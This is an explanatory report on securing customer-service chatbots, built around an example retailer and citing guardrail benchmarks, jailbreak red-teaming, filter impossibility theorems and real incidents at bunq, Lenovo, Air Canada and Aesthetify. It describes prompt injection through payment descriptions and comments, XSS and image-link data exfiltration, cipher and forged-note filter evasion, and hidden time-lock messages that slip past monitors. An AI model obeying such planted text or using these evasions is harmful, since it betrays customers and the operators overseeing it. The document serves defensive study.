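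On harmful requests, Jev held up best. When one sentence was added to requests they had blocked, GPT-6 Astra let through 56% and Jev only 9%. The researchers note that letting these through was not always a mistake, because the added sentence made the request milder. But Jev also wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 9–17% for the LLM judges.

Jev let through up to 29% of the phishing emails it had originally flagged when they carried forged notes claiming they had already passed a check. The same forgeries had never worked on harmful requests. The researchers suggest that Jev resists attack when it has a clear rule to check and is more vulnerable when it has to weigh a whole message, as it would when judging whether a customer's complaint is honest.

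Llama Guard 3 had the worst single result, even though it was trained specifically for safety. It caught 52 of 100 phishing emails, but adding a one-sentence false claim about the email's purpose made it miss 62% of those, so it caught only about 20. But the same sentence made Prompt Guard 2, another purpose-built classifier, flag more injections.

The LLM judges also changed their decision in 4.0–8.6% of cases when the researchers sent the same clean message again. An attacker may therefore get a blocked message through by resending it, which takes no skill.

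### Attacks that set off the alarm

Some attackers may want a guardrail to block harmless messages. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made image-checking guardrails classify ordinary pictures as unsafe by altering them too slightly for people to notice. The attack worked 78–84% of the time on four guardrails, even though the attacker didn't know what text would accompany the picture. Someone could post such pictures online, and a chatbot would then refuse requests from people who reused them. The method requires full access to the guardrail's internals, which anyone has if the guardrail is openly available.

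The retailer's chatbot has a cruder version of this weakness. If the guardrail screens the page on damaged goods together with its comments, one comment full of forbidden content could make it withhold the whole page from every customer. Screening each comment separately avoids this. Li and colleagues describe another possible attack, in which someone gets so many ordinary messages sent to human review that the staff have little time for the ones that matter. They did not explore it far, so it is unclear how well it would work.

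### When a second layer helps

Premise 3 says that one layer catches what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first filter. If the second filter's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of all attacks get through. But an attack that fools one filter may be likely to fool another with similar training. If the second filter misses 60 of the 100, 6% of all attacks get through. In general:

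share that passes both = share that passes the first × share of those that also passes the second

Each filter still misses 10% of attacks when tested alone, but the retailer has to test them together to find out whether the combination misses 1% or 6%. The number of harmless messages blocked is easier to predict. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, the two together block up to 2%.

An adaptive attacker can defeat a second filter by finding texts that pass the first, then revising them until one passes both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, and conclude that adding more detectors does not solve the underlying problem.

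Layers that work in different ways should share fewer mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned classifiers with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the activations of the model it protects. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Averaging the larger classifier's scores with the probe's stopped more attacks than using either alone or pairing the two classifiers. This supports the weak reading of premise 3, but only for recorded attacks.

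### Constitutional Classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, also ran one of the longest tests of any guardrail on their own system. The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, whose developers wrote a "constitution" defining harmful and permitted content. They used it to generate large amounts of artificial training data, then trained one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the model's replies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation.

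Attackers later found two ways around this design. They split a forbidden request into pieces scattered through benign text, or got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read alone. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the message that prompted it. The final version first runs a lightweight probe on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. It uses about a fortieth of the computation that the first exchange classifier needed.

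Anthropic then had people attack the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. A weakness counted as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. Anthropic also ran the system alongside a live model for a month without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

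This is far better than anything Nasr and colleagues found, and it shows that a guardrail can hold up against determined, paid attackers for a long time. It is less clear that the final version is harder to break than the one before it. Attackers found five serious weaknesses in the previous version in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7, so finding only one could easily be chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the count from paid attackers understates what the most skilled attackers can do.

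### The newest models

The model itself is another layer of defense, and it has improved. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. In a general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous version. When the model controlled a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% on similar scenarios, and attackers will look for different ones. But a retailer's chatbot that used this model would start out much better protected than the systems Nasr and colleagues attacked.

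OpenAI has also reported progress against jailbreaks. In its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% are left to OpenAI's other safeguards, which include classifiers and a later review of activity. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training methods and says that Astra also resists jailbreaks better over longer tasks.

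A newer model may not be better in every respect. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. An operator whose chatbot runs on a rented model therefore has to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

Choosing a better model may help the retailer more than adding a guardrail. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, putting PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the search's success rate from 100% to 94%. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, without a guardrail, lowered it to 75%.

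### Can a shop's guardrail match Anthropic's?

Constitutional Classifiers benefit from a narrow subject. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a classifier can be strict about them and rarely block a legitimate user. The retailer's guardrail has to stop dishonest refund requests, which look just like honest ones, so being equally strict would also block honest customers.

Anthropic encountered a milder form of this problem when it applied safeguards to subjects with many legitimate users. In June, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would send questions on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, to a less capable model. The company had set these safeguards cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is an upper limit and covers sessions,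 which can contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for weapons. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's blocks on biology questions by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

The attackers' goals differ too. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs long, accurate answers to many questions, and the tricks that get past a classifier tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such tricks and found that Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Someone stealing a refund needs only a single tool call with the right amount in it, so a drop in the model's scientific ability doesn't matter.

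Anthropic can also keep repairing its defenses. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, the company added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique, so it has the same limits as any fixed test. A kitchen shop would depend on its guardrail vendor to notice an attack, train a new classifier and release it, and the vendor may never hear about an attack that works only on the shop's refund tool.

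The retailer does have the advantage of being a less valuable target. Hardly anyone would spend 30 hours to steal $50. An attack becomes more worthwhile if the method works repeatedly, or if its inventor shares it with others, as happened with the Instagram takeovers.

### What rate limits and account bans add

Usage limits penalize each failed attempt, so they help most when a guardrail already forces attackers to make many. Suppose the retailer requires sign-in and closes an account after three blocked messages, and the guardrail blocks every failed attempt. An attacker who needs 21 tries, the median against PromptGuard, would lose six accounts and succeed with the seventh, so the limit would hardly deter her. An attacker who needs 198,000 tries, the number it took to find one serious weakness in Anthropic's system, would go through about 66,000 accounts and would probably give up.

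Not every failure triggers a block, so the real numbers of accounts would be lower. Attempts that an attacker makes on her own copy of the guardrail also don't count toward the limit, nor do attempts by someone who receives a finished method and succeeds the first time.

Bans also affect innocent customers. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages at random, about one in 1,000 customers who send 20 messages will have three of them blocked and lose their account. The rate would be much higher for customers who ask several questions about boning knives. A milder response is to restrict a suspicious account without closing it. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic offers the version of its top model with fewer safeguards only to organizations that apply and pass a check, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos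 5.2* (2026).

The retailer can't vet everyone who asks about a product, but it can base its limits on something harder to get than an email address. For example, its payment code could allow one refund per delivered order and send any customer's second claim within a year to a member of staff. An attacker with a hundred new accounts would then need a hundred delivered orders to get a refund on each account.

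## Whether a complete filter is possible in principle

Attackers got past the guardrails that researchers tested at length when they had enough tries, but a better classifier might have caught the messages that worked. Premise 2 would be strictly true if someone could build a guardrail that catches every attack. Security engineers and theoretical computer scientists have both argued, for quite different reasons, that nobody can.

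### What fixed SQL injection

Parameterized queries made SQL injection rare by keeping instructions separate from data. The programmer sends a command with a blank where Dana's order number belongs, and the database determines what the command does before it fills in the blank. It can then only compare whatever she types with the order numbers on file.

In his post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that good defenses against other well-known attacks also rely on a machine that handles instructions and data differently. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no separate place for data. David C sees detecting injections, marking passages as data and training models to prefer real instructions as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.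 Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable".

He stops short of calling a fix impossible. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further, presenting what it describes as the first impossibility theorem specific to prompt injection. As the title indicates, the theorem concerns models that convert instructions and data into numbers in the same way, so it might not apply to a model with a different design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone could build an LLM that provably separates instructions from data and is practical in scale and cost.

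That paper also doubts that separation would be enough, because false data can do harm even if the model obeys no planted instruction. Suppose someone writes in a comment on the retailer's help page that customers should send damaged kettles to a certain address. The comment gives the chatbot no orders, but a model that treated it purely as information could still pass the address on to Dana.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

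The obvious reply to David C is that an approximate boundary may be good enough. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trains models to approximate one. The ranking puts OpenAI's own system messages first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's messages, then whatever the tools return. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, and *B*ᵢ the set still allowed after that rank. Starting from all possible replies, the rule is:

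*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set is not empty, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

If the retailer limits the chatbot to kitchen goods and Dana asks for an answer in French, a French answer about kettles satisfies both the limit and her request. If she asks for a football report instead, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore her request.

The rule is exact, but training only makes a model likely to follow it. During training, an attacking LLM wrote messages that conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, tried them on GPT-5 Mini and revised them. A short program checked whether GPT-5 Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction and rewarded it when it did. This training raised the model's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on a fixed set of prompt injections that OpenAI uses internally rose from 44% to 100%.

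The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. They succeeded at 36.2% of their tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. An attacking LLM that trained against the improved model had a low success rate at first, but the rate gradually rose.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations. On average, models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, but resisted instructions planted in tool output only 69.6% of the time. In one setting, a shop assistant looked up a product whose description contained the planted instruction. Resistance varied widely with the instruction's goal. Models resisted 94.0% of the time when the planted text told them to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.4% of the time when it told them to misreport what the tool had returned. A detailed warning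 in the system prompt raised average resistance to planted instructions from 63.4% to 76.2%.

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in 1,824 fixed scenarios that the researchers ran five times each. The same model sometimes failed to resist when Jain and colleagues let an attacker adapt, so the first result does not show that the boundary is reliable.

### Filtering by meaning

David C's argument is about the model, and a separate filter might still catch instructions the model would follow. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can always judge correctly what a text means.

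Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, no filter can always determine whether a program will ever delete the user's files. If one could, it could also determine whether any program that deletes nothing ever finishes. Adding a line that deletes the files to the end of such a program creates a new program that deletes them only if the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine in general whether a program finishes.

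Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to texts of limited length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states the limit more exactly. A guard that receives the prompt can enforce a policy on outputs without error if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output complies. Such a guard can therefore enforce a ban on 16-digit numbers without error, but not a ban on all programs that would ever do harm.

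Even then, the theorem only rules out a filter that blocks everything harmful and nothing harmless. A kitchen shop could block all code, including every harmful program, and lose nothing. Blocking everything does more harm on other subjects. If the shop's filter blocked everything about burns, it would also block first-aid advice for a customer who had just picked up a hot pan.

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user gives the model a code that turns any text into another text. If a text is forbidden, its coded version must be forbidden too, because the user can decode it. But any harmless sentence stands for a forbidden one under some code. A filter that receives only the reply, and not the code, cannot rule this out, so it has to permit every reply or none.

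This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter doesn't receive the user's messages, which would usually contain the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover a filter that receives both sides of the conversation. They suggest that the user and the model could get around such a filter by agreeing on a secret key, using a standard method that protects the key even from someone who reads the whole exchange. A shop could defend itself crudely by rejecting any conversation full of long numbers.

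The argument does not apply to tool calls. The retailer's payment code accepts refund requests in only one fixed format and does not decode them, so a check at that point always receives the actual request.

Their third argument is that harmless pieces can combine into a forbidden whole. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that also have legitimate uses. An attacker could request each function in a separate chat and combine them afterward. A filter that examines one chat at a time would have no basis for blocking any of these requests, however accurately it interpreted the text. The attacker must know how to combine the functions, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge is a strong requirement in many cases.

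### Puzzles that a filter has no time to open

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that operators want a filter that uses much less computation than the model. The model can therefore carry out computations that the filter can't.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to open, however many computers work on them in parallel. The standard kind uses a number *n* that is the product of two large secret primes. To open the puzzle, a computer has to find

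*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Each squaring has to wait for the one before. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to shrink the exponent, so they need only a few thousand multiplications even if *t* is a billion.

The next step relies on the fact that a language model writes by choosing randomly between possible tokens. The attacker takes a model that writes ordinary customer messages and replaces the random numbers behind its choices with a puzzle and a forbidden request encrypted with the puzzle's answer. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers, so the result reads like any other customer message. The chatbot's model recovers the numbers from the message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle.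 If it could tell such messages from ordinary ones, it could also tell the puzzle from random numbers, and the proof assumes that nothing that fast can do so.

The proof has limited relevance to real chatbots because it constructs a model that searches customers' messages for hidden puzzles, which ordinary models don't do. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, that the theorem does not make every deployed model vulnerable. The attacker and the model need not share a secret, but someone must have built the model to respond to puzzles.

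Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) answer, in the ICLR version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator that has to audit models it doesn't trust. The retailer has little reason to worry about the theorem, because it rents its model from a supplier that has no reason to hide such a mechanism.

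The difference in ability that the proof relies on is real, though. Ball and colleagues disguised 1,097 jailbreak prompts with a simple cipher that shifts each letter, and the share that got past Meta's Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to 88%. That guardrail is small and old, and passing it doesn't mean the model behind it would comply. The retailer could also reject any message its filter can't read, but that wouldn't stop the messages in the theorem, which read normally.

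A second theorem covers filters on the model's replies, and it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. In this theorem, whether a reply is harmful depends on consequences that neither the model nor the filter has time to work out. The researchers give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. They add that a filter on replies is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Much of what the retailer wants to keep out of replies, such as insults and card numbers, is fairly easy to judge.

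### If the filter is as strong as the model

The theorem about incoming messages no longer applies if the filter has as much computing power as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald don't find this reassuring, because an operator that could trust such a filter could use it as the chatbot and discard the model. Otherwise, the operator would have two systems it couldn't trust.

That reasoning is persuasive for a model nobody trusts. But the retailer could run the same rented model twice, once to answer customers and once to check the answers, at roughly double the cost. Guo and colleagues tried this with their improved version of GPT-5 Mini. The human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%, although they also made fewer attempts per task. The proof that a filter must fail depends on a gap in computing power between the filter and the model, so it doesn't apply to this setup, but some attacks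 still succeeded.

*LLM Censorship* makes arguments that don't depend on the filter having less computing power than the model. Even with more computing power, a filter couldn't decide an undecidable question or see the other chats in which an attacker collected the remaining pieces of a prohibited answer.

### If the permitted replies are a short list

Glukhov and colleagues describe one arrangement that people can check completely. The operator writes a fixed set of templates with blanks for details such as names and dates, and the chatbot can send only these. Suppose the retailer approved 40 replies, such as "Your order will arrive on [date]". The model would choose one, and ordinary code would fill in the date from the order record. Staff could read all 40 in an afternoon, and no visitor could make the chatbot insult anyone or invent a returns policy.

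In theory, even a chatbot limited to a fixed list of replies can leak. An attacker who could control which reply the model chooses could have it encode hidden text, with each reply standing for one or more binary digits. Two permitted replies are enough, at one digit per reply. With 40, each reply carries about 5.3 digits, so a text of 1,000 characters would take about 1,500 replies. The attacker would learn no secrets this way if the access checks had kept them all out of the prompt. If the operator also restricted visitors' messages to a fixed list, it could work out every answer in advance and replace the model with a lookup table.

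The list guarantees the wording of each reply, but the model can still choose the wrong one. For example, a planted comment could lead the chatbot to tell Dana that her refund had gone through when it hadn't. A chatbot with 40 replies also can't explain how to descale a kettle unless somebody wrote that reply in advance. So Premise 2 can be strictly true of what the chatbot may say if the retailer gives up most of what it wanted an LLM for.

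### What a proof about a classifier covers

Even if no filter is perfect on all text, it might be possible to prove that one works on some of it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, May 2026) presents the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers. In image recognition, such proofs usually cover every picture within a small distance of a given one. Text has no obvious equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

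The researchers therefore worked with numbers inside the classifier. Its last step turns a list of numbers *x*, which represents the whole text, into a score between 0 and 1:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₐ*x*ₐ + *b*)

Here *d* is the length of the list (written as *a* in the subscripts), the *w*'s and *b* are fixed by training, and σ always rises as its input rises. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through the classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. The lowest score in the box is at the point that has the lower limit for each number with a positive weight and the upper limit for each number with a negative weight. If that point scores above the threshold, this is an exact proof that the classifier flags every point in the box.

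They applied the method to three classifiers they had trained, and every box contained points the classifier would let through. The largest classifier, based on Llama 3.1 8B, failed too, although in an ordinary test it had caught all 100 toxic texts and wrongly flagged only 3 of 100 harmless ones.

Some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below even the lowest threshold of 0.13, so the filter did miss real toxic texts. Scoring those texts would have shown this without any proof. A failing point, by contrast, may lie in a part of the box that no real text reaches, and the method can't turn a point back into words.

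A successful proof would also have covered only some harmful texts. The researchers built the box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 toxic texts, and when they tested 100 new ones, only 23% fell inside it. The proof would not have applied to the other 77%, or to kinds of harm other than toxicity.

The researchers also tried a looser guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The figure was 90% for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, an older and smaller model. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but it then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

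## Harm through requests that both controls allow

Even a guardrail that made no mistakes would block only the text its rules forbid. Under Premise 4, this is enough, because harm comes only through unauthorized access or recognizably forbidden content. But if every access check at the retailer applied the right person's permissions, and every guardrail did exactly what its maker specified, an outsider could still use the chatbot to deceive a customer. The chatbot could also still make false promises, send code to someone's browser or run up a bill.

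### A stranger's text in a customer's own session

The online bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security firm, Blue41, made the assistant act against a customer in a controlled test.

The attacker only had to send the customer €0.02 and write instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description, a field that anyone making a bank transfer can fill in. When the customer later asked a routine question, such as what her recent transactions were, the software fetched the transactions and put them into the prompt, including the description. The assistant then showed her a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm her identity again.

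Such a message is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears in the bank's own app and can mention real payments. A survey the bank published a month earlier, bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026), suggests many customers would believe it.

A perfect access check would have allowed all of this. The customer had signed in and asked for her own transactions. The description was part of one of them, and she was entitled to read it, just as she would be on her statement. The sender needed no special permission, since anyone who has the customer's account number can pay money into her account. A check that refused the request would have prevented her from seeing a payment she had received.

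The usual fix for a confused deputy, passing on the requester's identity, wouldn't have helped bunq either, because the request really did come from the customer. Hardy's compiler let a customer use the compiler's permissions, whereas bunq's assistant let a stranger use the customer's permissions.

The assistant also had guardrails. In Blue41's testing, a guardrail caught a crude injection with high confidence, but a description worded like ordinary payment data was hard to tell from a real one. The product team could object that the guardrail simply missed an injection, which would count against premise 2, not premise 4. The description did contain instructions, and a better guardrail might have recognized them. Vissers and Van hamme argue that the malicious intent wasn't obvious from the description alone and the danger arose only when the software combined it with the rest of the prompt.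 Their firm sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

A planted text that contains no instructions avoids this dispute. For example, a comment that gives a false returns address for damaged kettles only makes a claim. Kaya and colleagues found that real shops' chatbots repeat details from customers' reviews. Authorization allows the stranger to post the comment and Dana to read it. A guardrail could recognize the address as false only if it had the retailer's actual one.

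### Private data, outside text and a way out

Planted text can also make a chatbot disclose data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three features: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. Each feature is ordinary by itself, but the combination lets an attacker use planted text to make an assistant look up private data and send it to them.

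Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents the theft. If the retailer's chatbot read no comments or other outside text, only Dana could give it instructions, and she has no reason to steal her own data. If it had no access to orders and addresses, a stranger who hijacked it would find nothing private to take. If it had no way to send information out, Dana's address would appear only on her screen.

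The way out is the easiest of these to overlook. A chatbot that can't send email may still show images, and a browser loads an image by sending a request to the web address in the reply. The web address can include other text, such as Dana's street and postcode, which the server's owner then receives. A link does the same if she clicks it. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of attack by June 2025. The companies fixed almost all the flaws promptly, usually by closing the way out.

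Access checks miss the theft because they examine one step at a time, and each step is permitted. Dana may see her own address, anyone may read the comment, and the page may display images. The theft depends on the sequence, in which a stranger's text leads the chatbot to a private record and the contents of that record then go to an unknown server. To detect this, a check would have to track all these steps.

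An assistant that can't send data out can still deceive people. Even if it could only display plain text, it could tell a bank customer to call a certain number and read out a code, and a customer who did so would give away the data herself. Vissers and Van hamme also point out that a read-only assistant can mislead people. They discussed several fixes with bunq, including restricting outbound links and keeping unnecessary descriptions out of the prompt, and confirmed that the bank's changes worked.

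### False answers and binding promises

A false answer can harm a customer and cost the operator money even if nobody attacks the chatbot. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

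Both controls would have allowed this exchange. Anyone may ask about fares, and a polite reply about a refund form contains nothing abusive or secret.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. That requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal found all five.

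Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission." It regarded the chatbot as part of the website and held Air Canada responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

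The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price of the flights and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada had to pay because it had been careless, not because the chatbot's answer had become a contract. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could have protected it. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have been an LLM.

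A German court has since held a company responsible for an answer its AI chatbot made up. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the cosmetic treatment provider Aesthetify after the chatbot on its website said that the company's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

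Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the website texts it drew on had never made the false claim. Nobody disputed the point about the texts. The court still held Aesthetify responsible because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over its answers. Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The court found instead that many people particularly trust a computer's answers because machines seem less prone to error than humans. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

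Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), considers the two cases early signs that judges will hold companies to the same standards for chatbots as for fixed web pages. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority similarly tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

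Courts do not enforce every promise a chatbot makes. In June 2025, a man in China surnamed Liang used an AI system to look up a university, and it described a nonexistent campus. When he showed the error, the system's reply promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there and lost. The court reasoned that an AI system has no legal standing to make binding promises and that the developer had not authorized this one to make any on its behalf, Sixth Tone reports. The January 2026 ruling is final, and Chinese courts now base liability on whether the provider was at fault, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

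The two countries' laws differ, but the setting may matter too. Liang asked an AI developer's system about somebody else's university, whereas Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies agency law's distinction between actual authority, which is what a business allowed its agent to do, and apparent authority, which is what the business led customers to believe the agent could do. A chatbot with a company's branding and a customer-service role may have apparent authority to make promises that its instructions forbid.

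Access control enforces only the chatbot's actual authority. The retailer's payment code will reject a $200 refund, but if the chatbot tells Dana that she will get $200, it makes no tool call and the payment code never runs. The retailer may then owe her a refund that its payment code would have rejected.

The law on misleading chatbot statements is still developing. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) points out that traditional English rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, which autonomous AI systems call into question. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If courts adopt that view, companies will have more reason to worry about what their chatbots promise.

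### A reply that a browser runs as code

Web pages can contain code that the browser runs. If a website inserts a chatbot's reply into a page without first converting it to plain text, the browser may run part of the reply as code. This is a form of cross-site scripting, a flaw much older than LLMs that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser through a website that the person trusts.

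Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a flaw in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers sent one message that began as an ordinary question about a laptop but led the chatbot to include code in its reply. When the browser displayed the reply, the code sent the browser's session cookie to an outside server.

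At that point, the visitor had stolen only their own cookie. But Lenovo's server had saved the conversation, and visitors could ask to speak to a human. When a support agent opened the conversation, the same code ran in the agent's browser. With the agent's cookie, an attacker could have entered the support system without a password and perhaps read other customers' chats.

Access control would have approved every step, because visitors may ask about laptops and request a human, and support agents may open conversations. A server that received the stolen cookie would have treated the thief as the agent and correctly applied the agent's permissions. A guardrail that checked for abuse or confidential data would also have allowed the text, which looked like a product description with an image.

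Lenovo fixed the flaw after Cybernews reported it. The OECD's incident record, *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks*, has an AI-generated summary and treats the case as a security breach. Cybernews, however, reports only its own test. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it is unclear whether anyone else used the flaw first.

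A more recent case combines this flaw with planted text. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test of the AI assistant at the security firm's bank, which it doesn't name. The researchers got code to run in the browser within two minutes of first using the assistant. They also showed that an outsider could plant the code in an invoice or in the reference text of a payment. If a customer asked the assistant to list the month's transactions, the code could run in her banking session. Only the bank's demand for a second proof of identity might then have stopped the code from emptying her account.

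Payment references can't normally carry such code because banking rules exclude the characters it needs. That deterministic check worked as intended, but the model could restore the missing characters in its reply. The payment demonstration was not quite complete, because the researchers repeated some of the planted instructions in the customer's own message to avoid sending too many suspicious transfers. The bank fixed the flaw within hours of acknowledging the report, apparently by converting every reply to plain text.

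### Permitted use that costs too much

Anyone may talk to the retailer's chatbot, and the retailer pays for every reply. A list of denied topics might have stopped the people who wrote code with Chipotle's bot, but on-topic questions can be expensive too. *Let's burn some tokens* describes an automated visitor that keeps asking a shop's chatbot for long, detailed product comparisons. The chatbot allows conversations of any length, and any customer might ask one of those questions.

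The cost rises faster than the number of messages because the software resends the earlier turns each time. If each turn adds *m* tokens, the number of tokens the model has to read over *n* turns is:

*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *mn*(*n* + 1)/2

At 500 tokens per turn, a conversation of 200 turns makes the model read about 10 million tokens. Two hundred separate one-turn conversations would total 100,000. If the retailer's supplier charged $1 per million tokens, the long conversation would cost about $10, and a thousand like it would cost about $10,000. A discount for repeated text would lower that bill, and charges for writing the replies would raise it.

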